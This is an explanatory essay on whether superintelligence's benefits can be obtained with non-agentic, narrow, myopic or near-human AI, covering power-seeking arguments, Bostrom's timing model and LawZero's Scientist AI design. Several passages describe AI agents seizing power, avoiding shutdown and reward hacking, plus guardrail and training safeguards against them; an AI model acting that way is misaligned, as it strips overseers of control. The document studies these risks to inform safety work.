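# Can we get the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents?

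## What does the question ask, and why would anyone avoid building agents?

Superintelligent AI would be far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. Nobody has built it yet. Its hoped-for benefits include cures for diseases, an end to poverty and much faster science. People who fear it mostly fear one form of it, the agent, which uses a model of the world to make and carry out coherent plans in pursuit of goals. Perhaps a system could provide these benefits without being an agent, or without being a superintelligent one.

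The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay in a series on keeping such systems under control. He excludes tasks like noughts and crosses, where nobody can do better than a careful person. A system counts if it only just meets the standard on all the other tasks, even if more powerful minds could exist. Large organisations do not meet it. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, if Microsoft or Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best single player.

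Agency is a matter of degree. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also works the windows, to a machine that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Humans are somewhere in between. Grace thinks many useful machines could be less agent-like than humans, and imagines a robot that consists of a huge number of if-then reflexes and tidies the house reliably, but never looks for a new way to tidy.

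Today's best-known AI systems, large language models, start out near the mild end. In pretraining, developers feed a network vast amounts of text and adjust it until it predicts the next word well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and software adjusts the model towards whatever earned reward. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In one experiment, an agent's reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

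A language model is not much of an agent by itself. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how people turn it into one. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and a scaffold carries out the plan and feeds back the results. The scaffold is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into further steps or actions. Developers have an incentive to build such systems because a system that can finish a complicated job unattended can replace paid labour.

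### Why so many goals lead to power

The worry about superintelligent agents rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals have reason to seek power, resources and survival, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012) paired this claim with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. With some later additions, the argument runs like this.

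1. Skill at finding means does not settle an agent's ends, so a very capable agent could have almost any final goal.
2. For most of those goals the agent does better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources. A machine that exists to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off.
3. An agent with a good enough model of the world will notice this and include such steps in its plans.
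4. Developers cannot be confident, before they release the agent, that training has removed the tendency.
5. An agent far abler than people may succeed in getting the power it seeks, at their expense.

A superintelligent agent could cause harm without malice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a superintelligent system told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compared creating agents much more intelligent than people to playing with fire.

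He and others want to prevent loss of control, in which AIs gain decisive power that neither their designers nor their users intended them to have. Many AIs with different aims could cause this without a shared plan. Each could stop following instructions and go on trading and fighting with the others, and humans could end up sidelined or dead. The definition excludes power that people hand over voluntarily. It also excludes a dictator whose AI general conquers a neighbouring country on his orders, though that would also be bad.

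In the sequel to his essay, Carlsmith sets out the conditions an AI must meet for this story to apply. It must search over plans, including plans for taking power, then act on the plan it picks and stick to it. It must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with a coding task due in ten minutes, for example, may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help. Finally, seizing power must look better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative. Much of the recent philosophical criticism bears on this last condition.

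### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that most writers treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The third, stronger claim, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that these agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom moved from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, and Thorstad thinks the step fails. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

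In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow bases the objection on the effort that pursuing something useful can take. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth to him and would probably fail. He then uses decision theory to test the convergence claim, imagining an agent whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires and asking which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and leave it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third philosopher, disputes the tendency to keep present desires, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational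 without preserving its goals.

There are also attempts to prove convergence mathematically. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who measure an agent's power in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward it gets for being in *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later rewards. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The theorem compares two situations. The first leaves open every future that the second does, allowing for relabelling, and others too. Under most ways of shuffling the rewards among outcomes, the first gives at least as much power. After shutdown the agent can't reach any other situation, so under most shufflings it has reason to avoid being shut down.

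Thorstad replies that nobody gets their values by having their preferences shuffled. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of those preferences would favour a crime, but that doesn't make his decency a matter of luck. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. The same theorem then implies that most agents will enter the network. Either they will, and the danger has an easy fix, or counting shuffled rewards is a poor way to predict what agents do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also finds that the convergence argument needs substantial extra assumptions when applied to shutdown.

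Thorstad's criticism of the worry is stronger than his positive case that training will give AIs the scruples most people have. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise the objection, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do after long training that rewarded it for results.

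Tarsney set out to rescue the true part of the convergence claim. He proves that an agent with random goals leans towards power when one option clearly offers more of it, but often no option does. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and then draws at random from the other nine. Another lets the agent raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12 and leaves the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will take the first choice, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second, because 3 in 12 beats 1 in 9. Neither choice clearly gives more power, so knowing that agents lean towards power doesn't help us predict which one an agent will take. But near-absolute power would be close to the best option for almost any goal, because the agent could bring about almost any outcome it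 liked.

Carlsmith reaches much the same view by considering motives. He describes an employee who thinks she has about a 50-50 chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it, though success would mean living on the run. She may well stay honest because she likes her job, dislikes lying or fears prison. An AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes would have no such fear of failure, and if it had qualms about one route, it could choose another. Even a slight use for the power might then be enough to make it try.

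So the critics have substantially weakened the claim that agents in general will grab power. They have done less to weaken the narrower claim that agents will grab power when they can do so with little effort or risk, and a superintelligent agent is the most likely to be in that position. Its goals might be benign, but developers would have to be right about them beforehand. That is reason enough to seriously consider other ways of getting the benefits.

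### What would count as success

Carlsmith frames the problem in terms of two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means only avoiding loss of control, so it doesn't cover a terrorist misusing an obedient AI. Benefits means getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, but pursuing this goal can lead to loss of control.

Carlsmith counts any loss of Safety as failure and sorts the other outcomes by what people built and how much of it they can safely use. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents, which is the world's current position. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can safely use only some of the agents' abilities, for instance only mathematical research. They *solve* it if they build the agents and can safely use their main abilities. Solving the problem brings Benefits, but avoiding or handling it does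 so only if people can get the remaining cognitive work done by other means. Carlsmith calls the outcome victory if they can and "costly non-failure" if they can't. He would accept costly non-failure if necessary, but his series concentrates on solving the problem because he suspects that companies will build superintelligent agents quite soon, whether or not avoiding them would have been wiser.

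The word "main" in the definition of Benefits makes avoidance look more feasible than it might at first. The main benefits are most of the good that well-directed superintelligent AI could do, such as cures and new science, so a substitute only has to come close. It can be slower or more expensive, and the difference in speed may be small where laboratory experiments limit how fast research can go. But there are limits to how much slower it can be. Carlsmith regards a safety method that makes a system run a thousand times slower as having a very serious drawback.

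The other word is "access", which means that somebody has the necessary cognitive work available and is in a position to use it for these purposes, whether or not they do. If people could have cured cancer with the systems they had but never did, the test is still passed. The standard even allows for a totalitarian regime that has the systems and uses them mainly for bad ends. This is generous, and someone waiting for a cure might find it too generous, but it separates the question of what AI can do from the question of what people will do with it.

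Carlsmith uses the term "transition benefits" for the benefits that help people handle advanced AI itself. They include research on making the next generation of systems safe (or a warning that nobody can), protection against reckless developers, better coordination between governments and companies, and sound advice about what to do next. He cares most about these benefits and sees a case for aiming at them first, with AIs that fall short of superintelligence. A restricted system that provided them could be worth building even if it did little for medical goals such as curing cancer.

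### Four properties to limit

A superintelligent agent combines four properties that a developer might limit separately: it pursues goals, it is good at nearly everything, it can care about the distant future, and it is far abler than people. Each limit gives a different route to the benefits. (Carlsmith also mentions enhanced human brains, and even cognitively enhanced animals, but those are not AI.)

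A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals, so it does not choose its outputs to bring about a preferred outcome. For example, a weather program that forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain did not pick that number to make people carry umbrellas. A narrow system is highly capable in one field or a few and weak elsewhere, like a phone chess program that can beat a grandmaster but cannot book a train ticket.

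A limit on time horizon gives a myopic system, one that is trained for, or cares about, only near-term results. In Gallow's example, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, amassing resources would only delay the milk. Last, a limit on ability gives near-human agents, which are only somewhat better than a skilled person, though they may run faster and in many copies. An office of good bookkeepers working at ten times the usual speed would finish the year's accounts in a tenth of the time, without knowing anything that other good bookkeepers don't.

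Each of these limits weakens a different part of the case for worry. A forecaster has no plans that could include a bid for power. A narrow system may know too little about people and institutions to find a way to gain power, and a myopic one has no use for power that it would gain only later. A near-human agent may have plans and long-term goals, but it would probably fail if it acted alone, and if it understands this, it has reason not to try.

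Developers can combine the routes. The chess program is already a mixture, since it plans hard towards a goal but only on the board. A company could build a predictor that covers only chemistry, or give near-human agents only jobs that end within the hour, so that a second limit remains if the first fails. Limits can fail unintentionally. Carlsmith notes that planning could emerge in a model trained only to predict the next word, and that a system trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the far future, which would give it a very long time horizon. He also thinks that splitting an agent's work among simpler modules might make it safer, but warns that if the modules together make and carry out plans, the argument about power applies to the whole system.

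## Which benefits need more than human-level thinking?

How much people would lose by settling for a restricted system depends on what is delaying each benefit. A more intelligent machine brings a cure sooner if nobody has been clever enough to think of it, but it may make almost no difference if the idea already exists and patients are halfway through a five-year trial.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on how good a future with AI could be, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what else would be in short supply once intelligence was plentiful. Economists think about other resources in the same way. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

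Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Physical processes take time, since cells take days to grow and animal experiments can take months. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments obstruct many changes, sometimes for good reason. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by replacing an experiment on live animals with one on cells in a dish, but he doesn't expect the limits to disappear.

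The AI Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works unattended for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is closer to a huge team of near-human agents than to superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter on the essay complained that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stay at that level for the five to ten years he describes. Amodei addresses this in a footnote. He thinks AIs probably will build more powerful AIs, but that each gain in intelligence will achieve less than the last because limits other than intelligence remain.

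This makes his essay more useful here, because it largely forecasts what people could get without superintelligence. Those benefits could still come with danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks, Amodei uses the same definition for the level of AI that worries him.

### When thinking is the whole job

Proving a theorem takes thinking but no laboratory work. If a theorem would take people three years of thinking, a system that thinks 10 times faster would need less than four months, and one that thinks 1,000 times faster would need about 26 hours. Software is similar, although new programs often have to work with older, slower ones. A superintelligence would have its clearest lead over a near-human team in these fields. Speed might not be its only advantage, since some proofs may depend on an idea that no number of merely good mathematicians would have.

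Even pure calculation has limits. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow so quickly that a vast increase in computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead. Few of the hoped-for benefits can be achieved by thinking alone. A theorem does not cure anyone by itself, and someone still has to build and test a battery design that looks promising on a computer.

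### Why a cure may take almost as long

Amodei is most confident about biology, where he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that by then most cancer could be gone, Alzheimer's could be preventable, and people might live to about 150. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make this list, and he has a financial interest in AI because his company sells it.

He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. And many don't depend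 on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once.

This is mostly an argument for having more good researchers, and nothing in it requires a mind far beyond any human's. Amodei expects progress to speed up only tenfold because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year.

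Experiments limit the value of faster thinking. If a cure needs 3 years of thinking and then 7 years of trials, faster thinking alone can save at most 3 years.

| Speed of thinking | Total if trials take 7 years | Total if trials take 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 6.5 years |
| 10 times faster | 7.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 1,000 times faster | 7.003 years | 3.503 years |

Thinking 10 times faster than a human saves 2.7 years, and going from there to 1,000 times faster saves only another three and a half months. This result assumes that better thinking doesn't change the length of the trials. If better thinking can halve the trials, it saves three and a half years, far more than the last hundredfold increase in speed.

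But it also matters who can work out how to halve the testing time. If a near-human team can, it finishes in 3.8 years, and a superintelligence is again only a few months ahead. A superintelligence has a large advantage only if it finds a shorter way to test the cure and the near-human team does not, in which case it finishes in about 3.5 years and the team in about 7.3. Carlsmith leaves this possibility open, saying that superintelligent AIs might get much more out of limited data.

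Better thinking could plausibly shorten clinical trials by producing more effective drugs. According to Amodei, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth having. Other things equal, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Treatments for ageing are harder to test. Scientists might double the human lifespan within a decade and not know it, because nobody would yet have lived long enough to show it. Amodei hopes for a reliable chemical or physical sign of ageing that researchers could measure instead.

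So far there is little evidence that AI has shortened trials. New drugs normally go through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests whether the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 confirms the result in a large group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) gives a Phase 1 success rate of 80 to 90 per cent for AI-discovered drugs. Shroff's *Artificial intelligence designed drugs Hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials* (September 2026) gives a similar figure in its headline. The historical norm is about 50 per cent, according to ProMarket. In Phase 2, however, AI-discovered drugs succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time, which is no better than usual.

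If those rates hold, the chance that a drug gets through both phases rises from about 20 per cent to about 34 per cent, so three candidates would yield about as many successes as five did before. That would save money, but it wouldn't make any single trial shorter. ProMarket concludes that AI has made almost no difference to the trials and failures that account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug. According to a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, quoted by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, no AI-discovered drug had yet completed Phase 3.

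The pattern suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules that behave like drugs, but not at predicting which ones will help against a disease. The second skill would change the cure calculation most. However, the 2024 figures come from only about two dozen molecules, and from tools much weaker than the AI Amodei describes. They are evidence against the claim that AI has already sped up medicine as a whole, but we can't tell from them what a better system would do.

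Companies using near-human agents can also make up for a high failure rate by testing several drugs at once. If each of five different drugs has an independent 40 per cent chance of passing Phase 2, the chance that at least one passes is 92 per cent. A company that can afford all five trials and find enough patients may get its drug about as soon as a company whose AI picked the right one the first time.

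### When people have to agree

Amodei is less confident about poverty, because an economy involves so many people's decisions. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Corruption and weak institutions keep many countries poor, and people may refuse effective treatments they distrust. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and he thinks governments shouldn't let it even if it could.

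His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. Over ten years, that would turn $2,000 into about $12,400. Better decisions alone would turn it into about $5,200. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10 per cent in the late twentieth century, with human planners who got a few big decisions right. So good human-level economic advice can already be worth a great deal if a government follows it.

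Technology can sometimes reduce the amount of agreement needed. People need malaria treatment each time the disease returns, but they would need a lasting vaccine only once. Scientists might even wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, though neighbouring countries might want a say in the decision. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

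He sees no strong reason to think AI will advance peace or democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it, and it may be especially good at propaganda and surveillance. A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, extends this doubt to poverty and climate change, which it says persist partly because solving them would require large numbers of people and organisations to act against their short-term interests. There may be no solution that is effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone, and if so, greater intelligence would not help find one.

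That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since a cheap enough source of clean energy would make agreement on the climate much easier. Still, superhuman ability is of limited use when people refuse to agree. A superintelligent system could offer them better terms, but near-human systems could help do that too. It could also manipulate or force them, which is one of the things that made people afraid of superintelligence.

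### What delay costs

Even if restricted systems could eventually bring most of these benefits, people would die while they waited. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh those deaths against the risk from AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can either have a dangerous operation or live with a condition that will eventually be fatal. The paper considers only the interests of people alive now.

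In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence, if it goes well, keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if *x* is less than about 97 per cent. The huge gain in lifespan produces this startling figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

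Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Call the yearly death rate *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after it, and let *r* be the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has dropped to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Until then, another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths in that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rates, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still almost 19 per cent. In his more elaborate models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists and researchers can study it. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

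In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent. Much of the dispute is about whose interests count. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept far less risk of extinction. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that, all things considered, he would not endorse the narrower view that leaves those generations out.

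Other critics object that the model offers only two choices, superintelligence or the world as it is. They think people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without the autonomy or generality of superintelligence. Some of those benefits might make people wiser and better coordinated, and so less likely to take bad gambles later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take a similar view of medicine. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They expect a rushed superintelligence to kill the sick along with everyone else. They would rather speed up gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from narrow AI, and preserve the brains of people who die too soon in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Nobody has yet been revived this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate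 how much later the cures would arrive without superintelligence.

That delay greatly changes Bostrom's result. Suppose restricted AI would bring the same 1,400-year life expectancy ten years later, with no risk of extinction. Some people would die during those ten years, so the average person could expect about 1,100 years. Launching superintelligence now would then be better only if its risk of extinction were below about 21 per cent. If restricted AI were only one year behind, the limit would be 2.4 per cent. It is generous to assume that restricted AI carries no risk. Bostrom's original limit of 97 per cent would also stand if only superintelligence could ever stop ageing.

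Bostrom doubts that medicine from lesser AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach people all over the world. But treatments from a superintelligence would have to do the same, and his model lets the death rate fall on the day it launches. If the trials are the main delay, restricted AI might lower death rates almost as soon as a superintelligence would.

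He also accepts that a medical breakthrough would justify a longer wait. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then delay superintelligence for 50 years with fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would involve today. He thinks such breakthroughs are more likely if the most advanced AI is still decades away.

### Help that has to arrive in time

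Transition benefits, the ones that help people handle advanced AI itself, may be the hardest to get without superintelligence. Much AI safety research takes place on computers and doesn't have to wait for a seven-year trial, so thinking 1,000 times faster could speed it up much more than thinking 10 times faster. The research also has a deadline, because a way to make a new system safe is of little use after the system has escaped control. In Bostrom's model, safety research progresses fastest in the first weeks or months after the most advanced systems exist, when researchers can study them directly.

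The deadline may get closer as AI improves, because companies can use the same AIs to make the next generation more capable. Carlsmith says in a reply to readers on LessWrong that this work may well be easier to automate than alignment research, which aims to make AIs behave as people intend. A restricted system that doubled the speed of safety research would leave people worse off if other systems tripled the speed of everything else. Carlsmith therefore also wants developers to hold back on capabilities, even if they manage to automate safety research.

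Research can also be hard to judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how easily people can check it. The easiest tasks to check are those where success means a higher score. Much safety research is harder to check but resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Some is closer to philosophy, and people can check it only by thinking about it. Whether an AI's good behaviour in tests will last once it has real power is partly a question of this kind.

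*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage it. Where human judgement is systematically flawed, the research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Even correct results could add up to a misleading case that a system is safe. A drug based on a mistake will probably fail in Phase 2 trials, but a mistaken assurance about a superintelligent agent might pass every check people can think of and not be properly tested until after the agent's release.

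Transition benefits don't necessarily require superintelligence. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing AIs virtually all the work on their successors, along with strategic decisions. It proposes using AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because that is safer. But they must show good judgement where feedback is poor or absent, and not secretly work against the people who rely on them. The job also includes running research projects and managing other dangers, so a system that only answers questions could do just part of it.

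## Can a system predict better than any human without having goals?

Drug companies need to predict which drugs will help patients. A machine that could make such predictions better than any human might provide many of the main benefits of superintelligence without ever making a plan. In people, though, understanding the world comes with wanting things from it, and nobody has yet shown that a very capable machine can understand the world without having goals.

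Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system that predicts better than any human without having goals. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, for this purpose in 2025. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) takes the laws of physics as his model. A very good simulation of those laws would predict what happens to you without preferring any outcome.

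### Three parts of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

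One proposed test for goal-directedness is whether a system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. By this test, a program trained only to sort images correctly has no goal. If its developers make one kind of image count double, it has a slight preference. A language model that only predicts text has no goal as a predictor, but it easily acquires one. The people who wrote the text had goals, so a model that continues their sentences can end up acting as they would. Scaffolds and reinforcement learning can add more goals.

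LawZero wants a system with a great deal of intelligence, few affordances (ways to act on the world) and as little goal-directedness as possible. In principle either limit helps on its own, because a system with strong goals can do nothing if it has no way to act, and a system without goals has no reason to steer the world toward any particular outcome. In practice the limit on affordances is weaker, because anybody who acts on the system's answers gives it an indirect way to affect the world. Most of the case for safety therefore depends on the system not having goals.

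### From text to probabilities

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full design. Software first rewrites the training text, before any network learns from it. If a website states X, the software records that the website claimed X on a certain date, a step the paper calls contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven theorems appear as plain statements of fact. One of the paper's examples is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is true that the society published this claim in 2025, and a system can learn from that fact without treating the claim as true.

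A neural network called the Predictor then learns from these records. It takes a question and returns a probability. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from a given prior and body of evidence. The prior gives every possible account of the world some probability before any data arrive. The reasoner then raises the probability of the accounts that made the data likely and lowers the others.

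Suppose, using invented numbers, that one experimental drug in ten works, and that companies announce success for 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 60 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100 drugs, companies will announce that 63 work, of which 9 do and 54 don't. A drug announced as a success therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of working. If a direct measurement comes out well for 90 per cent of working drugs and 10 per cent of the rest, a good result would raise the probability that a drug works from 10 to 50 per cent. A system that took every announcement as fact would be wrong about 54 of the 63 drugs.

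In symbols, the posterior is

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the dataset of *n* records, and *y* is the statement whose probability someone wants to know, given *x*. The prior is meant to be broad, and it favours accounts of the world that have short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly over everything that language can express, so the Predictor only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, and never on what the answers would bring about. An honest Predictor can still be mistaken.

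A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of these statements. This adds slower reasoning to the network's first guess. The Explainer doesn't need to be neutral, for the same reason that a mathematician can use a proof from someone she distrusts, as long as she checks each step.

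The Explainer is also used during training. Whenever the data contain "this author wrote X", it must offer "X is true" as one possible explanation. The Predictor then has to estimate the probability that X is true as well as the probability that the author wrote it. Without this requirement, the Predictor would get little training on plain facts outside mathematics and the sciences, because nearly all other text consists of claims.

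Finally, a scaffold decides which answers to release. Before it releases one, a guardrail asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm H, first supposing that the answer goes out and then supposing that the system stays silent. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so for small risks the rule limits how many times over an answer may multiply the risk. An answer that raised it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would score about 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would block it. The rule assumes that silence is the safe choice, so it wouldn't suit a system that warns pilots about collisions.

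The same check works on other AIs. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor would forecast the consequences. Fornasiere and colleagues would also let members of the public ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do, because someone might ask how an expert chemist in his position would make LSD.

### Training that ignores consequences

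A network with random settings has no coherent goals, and neither does the exact posterior. The risk is that, on the way from one to the other, training passes through networks that have goals and stops at one of them.

The main defence is consequence-invariant training. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers, or what anyone predicts or hopes will happen. This rules out all reinforcement learning whose reward depends on the effects of the system's outputs, even if only effects in the next few minutes count. It therefore rules out the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards answers that human judges like. Developers also may not release several versions and keep the most accurate, because a forecaster of bank runs chosen that way might have been accurate because its forecasts caused the runs.

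The Predictor may still learn about consequences. It must be able to predict whether a new pesticide will kill bees, and even what will happen if it gives a certain answer. Developers may also record what happened after an earlier Predictor's answers and use those records, like any others, in a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider relabelling the future in a way that changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for every coin not yet tossed. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. The mirror image of this world is equally probable. A Predictor with the same symmetry cannot draw the number towards 5 from both sides, because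 it would have to draw it towards −5 in the same way.

It could still draw the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. So the symmetry protects only where a harmful outcome has equally probable alternatives, and the paper doesn't analyse how often real harms meet this condition. The symmetry is required of the training process rather than of each Predictor, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors by chance. The paper acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to certify that a training process meets the requirement, and it does not yet establish exactly how the mathematical rule relates to the plain one.

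### A limit on the chance of disaster

Training without any reward for harm could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm H by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor is one that underestimates the harm often or badly enough to let it happen.

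It isn't enough to say that such Predictors are rare among all possible networks. Accurate ones are extremely rare too, and training finds them. The authors therefore compare Predictors that are about equally accurate. They use a measure called the loss, which is zero for the exact posterior and larger for anything else, and sort Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

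probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Before training, some share of the randomly initialised networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

As an invented example, suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, the bound rises to one in ten. If C_bad is more than a billion, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the chance.

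The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before training, and the share before training is at most R_shell. The overall chance is an average of the after-training shares across all bands, so it is at most C_bad times R_shell. This bound holds for any finite C_bad, but C_bad must be small compared with 1/R_shell for the bound to imply safety. According to the paper, neither term can be computed directly in practice, and nobody has measured either in a real system.

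| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is very small | Informal argument, no measurement |
| C_bad is not large enough to cancel this | Informal argument, no measurement |
| The Predictor gets close to the posterior with enough computing power | Assumption |
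| The exact posterior, behind the guardrail, would be safe over the whole period of use | Assumption |
| "X is true" comes to mean that X is true | Assumption, with proposed tests |

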